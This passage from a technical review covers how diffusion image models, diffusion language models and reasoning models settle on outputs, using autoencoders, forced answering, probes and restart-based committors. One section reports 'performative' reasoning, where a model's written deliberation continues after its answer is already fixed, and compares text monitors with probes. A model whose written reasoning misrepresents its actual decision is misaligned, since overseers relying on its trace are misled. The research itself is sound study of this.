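starting from its contribution at moment 0. The sizes of the $u_i$ show when it enters. In 64% of ReSAE's features, at least three-fifths of the total (in squared size) fell on a single transition between moments, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the original activations. That comparison relies on ReSAE's own linear predictions. When Yeung and colleagues used plain differences between neighbouring moments, the figures were 59% and 37%, so much of the gap came from the choice of measure.

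### Switching the prompt at a known step

A better test introduces a change at a known time and checks whether the features reveal it. Yeung and colleagues used 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger. They generated an image from the first prompt, then started again from the same noise and switched to the second prompt at step 9, 19, 29 or 39.

They compared the features of the two runs in the region of the edited object and took the five that had changed most. They added up their entry profiles, weighting each by the size of that feature's change. They estimated that the switch happened at the first transition where this total reached half its maximum.

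With ReSAE, the estimate was exactly right in 60% of the 1,160 cases, and its rank correlation with the true time was 0.64. With the autoencoder trained on the original activations, the estimate was right in 25% of cases, the same as guessing, and the correlation was 0.01. That autoencoder placed 98% to 99% of switches at the first transition, where most of its features are concentrated. As a control, Yeung and colleagues used the second prompt from the beginning, and ReSAE correctly placed the change at the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

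The 60% is the best of several results. In the analysis Yeung and colleagues had specified in advance, a classifier chose the five features and set their weights, and the estimate was right in only 36% of cases. The method that gave 60% dropped to 46% when the profiles were based on plain differences. ReSAE beat the other autoencoder each time, so its advantage is real, but the size of that advantage depends on the details of the analysis.

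They also trained classifiers to recover the switch time from the features of different autoencoders. Guessing would give 25%.

| Autoencoder | Follows a feature through the run | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | yes | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Whole runs, original activations | yes | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
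| One dictionary shared by all steps | yes | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |
| One per step, trained on residuals | no | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |

Separate autoencoders for each step found the switch best when the classifier could use every feature. Each of their features belongs to one step, so the list of features that changed already shows when the switch happened. ReSAE's advantage is that it does nearly as well with five features and also follows each one through the run.

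ReSAE's drawback is that it reconstructs the activations less accurately, explaining 47% of the variance compared with 58% for the other autoencoder. Part of this loss arises because ReSAE rebuilds a run from the beginning and carries its errors forward. When Yeung and colleagues supplied the true previous activation, ReSAE explained 76% of the variance and the other autoencoder 72%.

ReSAE also did well on DiT-XL/2, the transformer-based generator from the synchronization-gap experiment. The researchers switched the class label at one of three steps. In a comparison specified in advance, ReSAE found the switch from five features in 62% of cases, and a time-aware autoencoder modelled on TIDE did so in 54%. The two methods did equally well once the researchers removed information about the overall size of the change.

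A prompt switch is easier to find than a decision. The two runs in this test start from the same noise, and the sampler normally adds no more, so they should be identical until the switch. Anyone with the full activations could look for the first step at which they differ. An ordinary run has no matching run to compare against. A residual also contains whatever a linear prediction misses, including the nonlinear growth of a small early preference. ReSAE might therefore place a choice at the step where its effects become large, even if most runs restarted from an earlier step would have reached the same outcome.

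### When words settle in a diffusion language model

Some language models also generate by denoising. LLaDA and Dream, two open examples, start from a row of blank positions called masks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position, and a program fills in some of those positions with the predicted tokens. Researchers can therefore read provisional answers at every step without a probe.

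Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, defines token commitment as the earliest step after which the prediction at a position no longer changes:

$$c = \min\{t : \hat{y}^{(t')} = \hat{y}^{(t)} \text{ for all } t' \ge t\},$$

where $\hat{y}^{(t)}$ is the top prediction at step $t$. Other researchers use the same words differently. Suppose the model predicts "cat" for a position at steps 1 to 3 and "dog" from step 4 onwards, and the program fills in "dog" at step 6. By Lu's definition, the position commits at step 4. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) would put its commitment time at step 6, when the program fills it in. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) calls a token stable once its top prediction has stayed the same for three consecutive steps, so it would accept "cat". The advantage of that rule is that a program can apply it during the run, whereas Lu's definition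 requires the whole run. Filling in a position isn't always final either. The decoder in *Don't Commit Alone* (2026) can overwrite a visible token in the current block of text if the model becomes confident enough in another.

Lu masked 40% of the tokens in 200 short Wikipedia passages and let LLaDA-8B-Base restore them in 32 steps, repeating the experiment three times with different random seeds. The model committed to numbers earliest, at step 3.4 on average, followed by nouns at 4.1 and verbs at 4.5. Function words, such as "the", followed at about 4.9, and punctuation marks came last at about 5.0. The order was consistent across the three experiments, but the averages span only 1.6 steps.

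Tokens that committed early were not reliably correct. In one of the three experiments, about 62% of the tokens that committed at the first step were correct, compared with about 30% of those that committed at steps 5 to 9 and slightly under half of those that committed later. A straight line fitted to these figures would miss the rise after step 9.

Lu also trained probes on the model's last layer to predict each masked token and its part of speech. Accuracy on part of speech was 58% at the first step and 60% at the last, while accuracy on the exact token rose from 13% to 16%. Both changed little, so the result mainly shows that part of speech is easier to read throughout, although Lu describes it as coarse information emerging before fine. The token probe was also weak. A third of the test tokens never occurred in its training data, and the model's own predictions were far more accurate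 than the probe's for tokens that committed at once.

### When masking does the most damage

Lu tested when the text was most sensitive to disturbance by masking 20% of the tokens again at a chosen step and letting the model continue. Final accuracy fell by about one point when the tokens were masked at the start, and by up to 11 points when they were masked around steps 15 to 18, long after the average token had committed. The model may therefore be unable to recover a stable prediction after losing it.

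The total drop combines damage to the tokens that Lu masked again with damage to tokens at other positions. At step 2, the total drop was only 3.1 points, but 3.0 of these came from other positions. At the later peak, 99.7% of the drop came from the tokens that had been masked again. The peak of the combined curve is therefore a misleading guide to when one token can still redirect the others.

### What simple readouts miss

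In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) studied a different kind of diffusion language model, which refines vectors and turns them into words only at the end. In the models they tested, the decoder that produces the words takes the surrounding text into account. They replaced it with a linear readout that handles each position separately. The readout chose the same token as the decoder 97.2% of the time in the ELF model and 95.7% of the time in AURORA.

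In ELF, the disagreements between the simple readout and the original decoder were concentrated in numbers and rare words, which can matter more than their share suggests. Du and Ma corrected half of the disagreements and scored the resulting text with a separate language model. Correcting the rarest words first improved the score more than correcting a random half. Starting with the words the original decoder was least certain about did worse than correcting a random half. When they kept some positions fixed and altered the vectors around them, the original decoder changed 1% to 2.4% of its choices at the fixed positions, but the simple readout could not change any. These experiments tested finished states, not timing. But anyone who used such a readout to date commitment would be most likely to get numbers wrong, and the answer to a maths problem is often a number.

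A readout can also detect how far the run has progressed. LLaDA and Dream receive no explicit timestep, but *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) still estimated the share of filled-in positions from the state at a single token. Averaging activations over many texts at the same stage of denoising cancelled the content and kept the signal of progress. The averages correlated with the true stage at 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.96 in Dream.

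This signal affects the output. When Rulli and colleagues replaced the current stage's average in a late layer with the average for a later stage, the model became more confident. Changes in an early layer mostly disappeared by the last layers. So confidence may rise during a run partly because the model's state encodes that the run is nearly finished. A probe for commitment should be compared with one given only the stage of the run.

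### Does early settling predict the answer?

Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the speed at which one run settles predicts what other runs will do. He collected 20 runs for each of 100 questions from four benchmarks, using two versions each of LLaDA and Dream, or 32,000 runs in total. For every run he calculated $S(t)$, the share of the final output already settled after a fraction $t$ of the run, and took the area under this curve. The area is the same as

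$$\int_0^1 S(t)\,dt = 1 - \bar{\tau},$$

where $\bar{\tau}$ is the average settling time of the positions. Like other averages within a run, it can't distinguish an output that settles all at once halfway through from one in which half the positions settle at the start and half at the end.

He then averaged the area over the 20 runs of each question. The average was at least 0.9 in 419 of the 1,600 combinations of model and question, and in 418 of these at least 90% of the runs gave the same answer. Slow settling was much less informative, because 1,013 of the other 1,181 combinations also had this level of agreement.

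Amador Díaz López used the share settled at four separate points of a single run to predict whether the other 19 runs would disagree with one another. The prediction had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for one based only on the model and the benchmark. One run therefore contains some information that would otherwise require repeated sampling. But when the answer is a single token, the measure only records when the program filled it in. The association was less than half as strong for longer answers, with no clear association on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

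Outputs that settled early were also more likely to be correct. In 78 cases, though, the output settled early and nearly all the runs agreed on a wrong answer. These cases made up 13% of all wrong answers, and checking how early the output settled or whether the runs agreed would not have caught them.

The order in which positions settled also varied. In the longer outputs that settled fastest, most positions settled from left to right, although these models can fill in text in any order. But Amador Díaz López describes a 2026 study by Yeom and colleagues in which LLaDA, when allowed to choose the order on GSM8K, could commit to an answer while much of the reasoning before it was still blank.

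## Stopping a reasoning trace early and forcing an answer

A diffusion language model gives a provisional answer at every step, but a reasoning model normally writes its answer only at the end. To find out what it would have answered earlier, researchers stop its reasoning partway and make it answer, which is called forced answering. Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023 to test whether models rely on their written reasoning, and more recent studies use it to estimate when the answer becomes settled.

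### The procedure

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) sets out the steps. The model first writes a complete trace with steps $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The experimenter then takes the question $C$ and the first $i$ steps, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words $P$ of an answer (such as "The final answer is"), and lets the model finish:

$$C\; R_1 R_2 \dots R_i\; [\text{end of thinking}]\; P \;\longrightarrow\; A_i.$$

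Doing this for every $i$ gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning. Each cut is a separate branch, so it doesn't affect the original trace.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24. It calculates that 17 × 20 is 340 and then that 17 × 4 is 68, adds them to get 408, and checks the sum. If we force an answer before the first step and after each of the four steps, the answers might be 398, 340, 408, 408 and 408. By this test, the answer is stable from the second step, one step before 408 appears in the trace. The 340 is an intermediate result that the model gave only because it was forced to answer.

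Models don't always stop reasoning when the trace is cut. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that when researchers cut it very early, some models continued their reasoning in the answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only an answer. For this reason, the arithmetic experiment in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excluded replies that resumed the calculation.

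A forced answer can also be worse than the one the model would have reached by continuing. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) examines cases in which the model failed when forced to answer but succeeded when it continued freely from the same point. In 59% of these failures, it produced only one or two characters, as if the cue to answer had made it skip the calculation. In another 11%, its answer was nearly right, with an error such as a wrong sign. The gap between forced and free answers closed as the cut moved towards the end of the trace. A wrong forced answer early in the trace is therefore weak evidence that the outcome was still undecided.

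### Early answers to easy questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final choice. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each trace, they forced an answer, applied a trained probe to the activations so far, and showed the text so far to another language model. This text monitor had to predict the first model's final choice, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

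On MMLU, forced answers and probes predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared the slopes of these accuracy curves. For DeepSeek-R1, the forced-answer and monitor slopes differed by 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its answer is already predictable with high confidence.

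These curves average over questions at the same relative position in the trace, so they don't show whether single traces settled gradually or abruptly.

One of their counts does treat traces individually. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. By this test, about 41% of the traces were settled before the reasoning began. In one of their examples, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one answer a probability above 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

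On a question about Python, however, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A probe confidence of 90% at one step therefore doesn't mean the model has committed to an answer.

The gap between the monitor and the other methods also depends on the monitor's instructions, which were to ignore mere mentions of an option and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. If the instructions had encouraged earlier guesses, the monitor might have matched the other methods sooner.

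### A jump within single traces

Scalena and colleagues looked for abrupt changes inside individual traces. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$, the probability of the answer's first token. They then defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that brought the largest increase:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, confidence was mostly close to its starting or final level. In all the traces analysed, it stayed above the midpoint after the boundary.

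The boundary's position varied more between models than between tasks. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b traces with confident but temporary guesses before the boundary averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text before and after the boundary matters equally by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a harder maths competition. They changed a random share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction, then forced an answer.

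| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer unchanged, corruption before the boundary | Answer unchanged, corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is biased towards finding a difference at the boundary. When the experimenters corrupted the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. They left the earlier text intact when they corrupted the later numbers, and that text was already enough to produce the answer. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier numbers and keep the rest of the trace.

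Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer, but 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong. The answers may have changed because the later text often repeats the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given a finished trace tends to copy the stated answer instead of redoing the steps. Corrupting a finished trace therefore tests how the model reads it, which may differ from how the model used each step while writing it.

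### How sharp is the boundary?

The evidence for a sharp change is the ratio of 4.6. The existence of a boundary doesn't show one, because every series of numbers has a largest increase, and the formula would select a boundary even if confidence rose by almost the same amount with every sentence.

Ordinary noise can't easily explain that ratio. Among 100 random steps from a normal distribution, the average largest step is only about 1.2 times the average second largest. But the ratio also depends on whether the steps are measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose three successive sentences each raise the log-odds of an answer by 4, from −6 to −2, 2 and 6. The probability then goes from 0.002 to 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, and its largest increase is 6.5 times the second largest. So a single jump in probability could be the middle part of a steadier change in log-odds.

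Scalena and colleagues also excluded three kinds of trace:

- those in which the model was right without any reasoning;
- those in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 between no reasoning and the full trace;
- those in which two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, which would make the confidence measure unreliable.

The last rule removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME 2025. The other two kept only traces where reasoning made a large difference, so every remaining trace had a substantial rise to find. That rise didn't have to happen in a single sentence, but this selection means the result provides little evidence about traces that were settled from the start or stayed uncertain. By comparison, Li and colleagues found large jumps in fewer than half of each model's responses to competition maths problems,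 although they used different models and completed the responses freely instead of forcing an answer.

Boppana and colleagues found that question difficulty strongly affected how early the answer was available, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more. The exclusions may also explain this disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions that a model can answer without reasoning, which is where Boppana and colleagues would expect the earliest commitment.

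*The Last Word Often Wins* reports that fewer than 4% of the answers the model eventually got right were available after the first step, and that average accuracy rose gradually from there. The average can't show how abruptly individual traces changed, but these results rule out early commitment for most of them under this test. Scalena and colleagues therefore have good evidence of a dominant jump in the traces they kept, but not in reasoning traces in general.

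### Stopping at the boundary

If the text after the boundary adds little, a program could save computation by stopping there. Forcing an answer after every sentence would take too much computation, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the activations whether the model had no guess, a temporary guess or its final one. They compared the probe with a rule that cuts every trace at the same fraction of its length.

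The average position of the boundary was a poor guide to where any one trace could safely stop. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b was right 80% of the time with full traces, but cutting them at a fixed fraction could reduce this to 57%. Stopping as soon as the probe indicated a final guess kept 89% of the original accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such readings in a row kept 98% and saved 26%.

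The probe was better at saving tokens than at finding the boundary. On MATH-500, it fired at exactly the right sentence in 27% of traces for gpt-oss-20b, 15% for gemma-4-26B and 4% for Qwen3-14B. It usually fired late, which uses extra tokens but seldom changes the answer. Boppana and colleagues got similar savings with DeepSeek-R1. Stopping once their probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens.

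Expressions of doubt in the text are a less reliable guide. In Scalena and colleagues' traces, words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues found fewer moments of reconsideration, realisation or backtracking in the DeepSeek-R1 traces that were confident throughout (0.020 per step) than in the others (0.045), but these moments didn't consistently come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction. They may therefore help identify uncertain traces without showing when the uncertainty ends.

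### Measuring a preference token by token

Recording only the first token of an answer can be misleading, as the example of 49 and 420 shows. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring $\delta$, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", over all the tokens of a verdict. If several phrases express the same answer, they first add the probabilities of those phrases. They count a run as committed once $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and no longer flips before the verdict. They call the number of tokens between that point and the verdict the lead. They ran Qwen3-4B on 352 short problems of four kinds, then repeated the experiment with templates that controlled the format more tightly.

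| Task | Mean lead, tokens | Mean lead, tighter format | Mean number of flips | Simple live rule predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of four numbers even? | 17.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 52% |
| Same task, reworded | 19.7 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 52% |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 51% |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 95% |

The means exaggerate the typical lead, since the median was only 9 or 10 tokens in the three versions of the even-number task. The reply had five fixed lines, and the fourth stated whether the total was even or odd. The program that timed the verdict looked only for "yes" or "no" on the last line, so a human reader would have known the answer one line earlier. A lead of 10 tokens probably reaches back to about where the model writes the total. In these tasks, the model often settled on its answer soon after writing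 the number that determines it.

The comparison of two sums is a better example of early commitment. The model stated its verdict after about 37 tokens on average, and its preference was already stable 31 tokens before that, almost from the beginning. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of these it had committed to the wrong answer before stating it.

### Why greedy continuation proves nothing

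Simply stopping the model at some token and letting it continue can't test when the answer was fixed if the model uses greedy decoding, which means it always takes the highest-scoring token. Zhang and colleagues point out that reaching the same answer is then a tautology, because the model writes exactly the same text again. The answer would appear to be fixed at the first token, even in a trace where the model's preference flipped six times.

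Forced answers and $\delta$ avoid this tautology because they measure continuations that the model did not write at that point. But they show only what the model would answer if it stopped, or which verdict it favors at that point. They don't show whether different random draws could still have led to a different answer. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments. Scalena and colleagues sampled their traces at random but decoded each forced answer greedily. A sentence that changed the odds between two answers from 90:10 to 60:40 would therefore leave the forced answer the same, although the recorded confidence would fall.

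### Why commitment can't be read off live

Zhang and colleagues' commitment time depends on the eventual answer and on whether the preference will flip again, so a monitor can't calculate it during the run. They therefore also tried a rule that uses only past and present values. It stops the run when $\delta$ has a margin of at least 2 and has favoured the same answer for three tokens in a row.

In the even-number tasks, the rule stopped the trace almost immediately, about 41 to 53 tokens before the verdict, and predicted the answer no better than chance. The early preferences were strong enough to trigger the rule but didn't last. In the comparison task, where preferences rarely flipped, the rule predicted the answer correctly 95% of the time.

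Rules tuned on some of the replies predicted 90% to 100% of the answers in the others. However, these rules also used the position in the template, for example by waiting until the reply was 65% complete. This works when every reply has the same five lines, but when a model reasons freely, there is no template to indicate how much is left.

A program can judge whether an answer is settled during the run, without seeing later answers. *VERS* (2026) counts an answer as settled when four forced answers in a row agree, which happened after a median of about 540 tokens. The model can still change its answer after that, so any such rule only predicts commitment, and its error rate has to be measured separately.

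### Stopping now and carrying on

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often a model abandons a correct forced answer. They gave MATH-500 problems to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and forced an answer every 512 tokens. For each of 379 traces, they had the model continue four times from the first point where the forced answer was correct.

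Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but the entire loss came from a small share of the points. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, while at 13 points at least two of them lost it. New continuations from the twelve points whose original traces had ended with a wrong answer were right 48% of the time, compared with 98% for the rest. Continuations from a stable forced answer therefore nearly always ended correctly, but in a few problems they did so only about half the time.

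Conversely, forcing an answer can make a model seem to have switched to a wrong answer when its eventual answer is hardly affected. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a hint, a sentence in which the model appeared to notice a mistake and change its answer to a wrong one. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32% of the time and gave the hint's wrong answer 64% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it was right 94% of the time, almost the same as without the hint.

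Zhou and colleagues explain why predicting the final result doesn't settle whether to stop. Let $\Phi_t$ be the probability that a run continued from step $t$ ends with the correct answer. On average, this probability can't be expected to rise or fall:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{everything up to } t] = \Phi_t.$$

$\Phi_t$, the committor for a correct answer, is the probability that a trace will end correctly. If it were expected to rise at the next step, a correct forecast would already include the rise. Two traces can both have a 50% chance of ending correctly even though, if stopped now, one would be right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Stopping helps the first and harms the second. The equation also means that the average of $\Phi_t$ over all runs stays constant, however suddenly each run settles on an answer.

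### When easy traces drop out

Averaging over traces at the same token count causes another problem, because traces finish at different times and then drop out of the average. Suppose three of four traces give the right answer when forced, and two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the unfinished traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the forced answer after $T$ tokens is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $\tau$ be the length of the trace. The change in the average between $T$ and a later point $T'$ is then

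$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T')-A(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{answers changed}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{traces dropped out}}.$$

Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the small model's average accuracy fell by 8.3 points. Summed over 512-token intervals, improvement in the traces still running raised the average by 8.5 points, while the loss of easier traces lowered it by 16.8. Most of the traces still running kept or improved their answers, but the combined curve made long reasoning appear to damage them. Matching traces by relative position, as Boppana and colleagues did, keeps every trace in the average but mixes the middle of short traces with the middle of long ones.

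The same effect appeared in an earlier study of how soon a model's success becomes predictable. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems and trained probes on its activations after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens of reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. The AUC was already 0.84 after four tokens. The probes' accuracy later declined, which David attributes to the easier traces having finished. Only 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running by 512 tokens.

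The probe predicted whether the answer would be right, not what it would be, so this result isn't evidence that the model had chosen an answer after four tokens. Someone can expect to fail an exam question without knowing which wrong answer they will give.

Much of the probe's predictive power may also come from detecting which problems are hard. The model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only the difficulty label would have an AUC of about 0.77. Within each group, the probe's AUC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. The probe therefore detected more than the two labels, but that could include finer differences in difficulty. David also limited the output to 512 tokens, so some failures may have been solutions that were cut off.

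### A decision that appears at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a task where the model's decision became readable only at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict this decision from single positions in the trace.

| Position in the reasoning | AUC for the decision |
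|---|---|
| 25%, 50% and 75% | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End | 0.98 |
| Conversation text alone, without activations | 0.63 |

For at least three-quarters of the reasoning, the probes did about as well as a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. Boppana and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, where the model committed early. The probe could detect an early decision in a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, where its AUC was 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

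One reason for caution is that the probe could be reading text such as "I should stay silent", which the model may have written by the end of its reasoning. Linear probes can also miss information that is spread over many tokens. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, Boppana and colleagues' linear probes averaged only 32% accuracy and improved mainly towards the end, while probes that combined activations from many tokens averaged 88%. Such a probe might have detected the decision to speak at an earlier point in the trace. The experiment also covered only 196 examples and four positions, so it can't show how abruptly the decision emerged in the last quarter of a single trace.

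Forcing the model to decide halfway through its reasoning changed the decision in 28% of cases. But replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed it in 40%, nearly always towards speaking. Without any reasoning, this model almost always speaks. Interrupting it therefore pushes it towards speaking regardless of its reasoning so far, and a study of forced answers could mistake this for an early preference. Mendi and Bent still found that the content of the reasoning had a modest effect when they compared the half-finished reasoning with the filler.

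### Asking the model afterwards

Asking the model later what it had decided doesn't avoid these problems. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers take a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. He tested a version of the secret-number guessing game he had described, with ten numbered options, on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten.

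Asking at several points in the conversation produced different answers, such as 3, 7, 1 and 8. The model had not made a choice at any of these points, so the differences don't show it changing its mind. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability and their answers almost stopped varying, so they could keep a secret choice once it was in the text. When Shkolnikov picked an option by random sampling and added it to the conversation, the models' later preference followed it in about 99% of cases. Their explanations followed it too, so a plausible reason for a choice is no evidence that the reason came before the choice.

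A forced answer can mislead in the same way, because the cue adds text before the model replies. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their cue pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have kept evaluating. An answer forced at the tenth sentence shows what the model would output if stopped there, but the model may not have settled on an answer by then.

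## Restarting from the same point many times

Researchers estimate the committor, $q$, by continuing a run many times from the same point, with fresh random draws each time, and counting how often it ends in a given outcome. The term comes from the study of rare transitions in chemistry and physics. In *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* (2021), it means the probability that a trajectory reaches the products of a reaction before it reaches the reactants. An AI model's run has a definite end, so researchers only need to record how each continuation ends.

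Forced answering measures the answer a model would give if it stopped reasoning, which can differ from the answers that restarts reach. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first on track to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The share of restarts that ended correctly had been falling since sentence 6, but it rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Forced answering did not detect the change, because the model had started on a new method but had not yet done the calculation.

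After Zhou and colleagues inserted a misleading hint, most forced answers were wrong, but runs that continued nearly always reached the right answer. Forced answers can still predict a run's final answer, as they did for Boppana and colleagues on general-knowledge questions.

### What 12 restarts can show

Suppose 11 of 12 restarts from a half-finished picture end as a horse. The estimated committor is 11/12, or 0.92, and its standard error is

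$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{12}} \approx 0.08.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the chance that the picture becomes a horse runs from 0.62 to 0.998, so that outcome could be almost certain or only moderately likely. Even if all 12 restarts agree, the chance of a different outcome could be as high as 22%, because at that rate all 12 would still agree 5% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many restarts.

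The table shows how often an image would pass Khilar's 11-of-12 test at a single noise level.

| True committor | Chance that at least 11 of 12 restarts agree |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 99% |

An image with an 80% chance of becoming a horse passes about a quarter of the time, and one with a 95% chance fails about an eighth of the time. Khilar also requires an image to pass at every lower level. This removes some lucky passes but gives a nearly settled image more chances to fail. The rule is therefore more useful for estimating a median over many images than for timing any one of them.

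### When images settle

Khilar generated 320 images, paused each at 12 noise levels between 7.9 and 0.1, and restarted it 12 times from each level. A separate classifier, which was 98.4% accurate on test images, labelled the results. Half of the images had settled on vehicle or animal by a noise level of 2.4, and half had settled on their exact class by 1.1. Reasonable changes to the definition of "decided" moved these noise levels by about one test level, or a factor of about 1.5.

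To find when the model chooses between two classes, Khilar pooled the restarts of all the images that ended in either class. The cross-over rate is the share of those restarts that switched from the original image's class to the other, ignoring restarts that ended in neither. A pair counts as decided once this rate stays below a threshold. The table gives the median noise level at which pairs of each kind were decided.

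| Cross-over rate stays below | A vehicle and an animal | Two vehicles | Two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

The order is the same at every threshold, which is good evidence that coarse choices tend to come first. The timing is much less certain, since it changes by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.5 between the strictest and loosest thresholds. The order can also differ for individual images. For example, "automobile" may be ruled out while "truck" and "deer" both remain possible.

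Selecting runs by their outcomes can make the runs appear to commit earlier than they do. Khilar's first version of the pair measure only used paused images if at least six restarts ended in one of the two classes. At high noise, this kept images that were already heading towards one of those classes, and the median decision levels were 3.7 to 5.4. Pooling the restarts without that requirement lowered the medians to between 1.52 and 3.15 at the 10% threshold.

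### Right order, wrong time

Khilar's population measure, which requires less computation, is the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes split into two humps. Its rank correlations with the restart results were 0.73 to 0.88, but its timing was less reliable. With log-odds, the humps split at a little over a third of the noise level at which restarts showed a decision (using the 10% threshold), so the population appeared to divide long after individual images were decided. When the same scores were converted to probabilities, the split came at 1.7 times that level, well before the individual decisions. Log-odds also exaggerated the gap between broad and fine distinctions, placing splits between vehicles and animals at 5.8 times the noise level of splits between two animals, compared with a ratio of about 2 from the restarts.

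The two-point example from the theory section shows why the scale matters. The log-odds of ending at +1 are $z = 2x/\sigma^2$, and their density is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2 z^2/8}\cosh(z/2),$$

which splits into two humps at $\sigma = 1$. Converting $z$ to a probability squeezes large positive and negative values together near 1 and 0. The density then becomes proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2 z^2/8}\cosh^3(z/2),$$

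which splits at $\sigma = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The runs and their committors are identical in both cases. Only the committor has a meaning that doesn't depend on the scale, since it is a probability of reaching a named outcome.

### Comparing the model with its training data

Judging whether a model commits at the wrong time requires a standard. A perfect model's committor equals the probability of each class given the noisy picture, so Khilar compared the restarts with a classifier's estimates of that probability. The two agreed well on average, with a small excess disagreement around $\sigma = 1.1$ that could come from either the model or the classifier.

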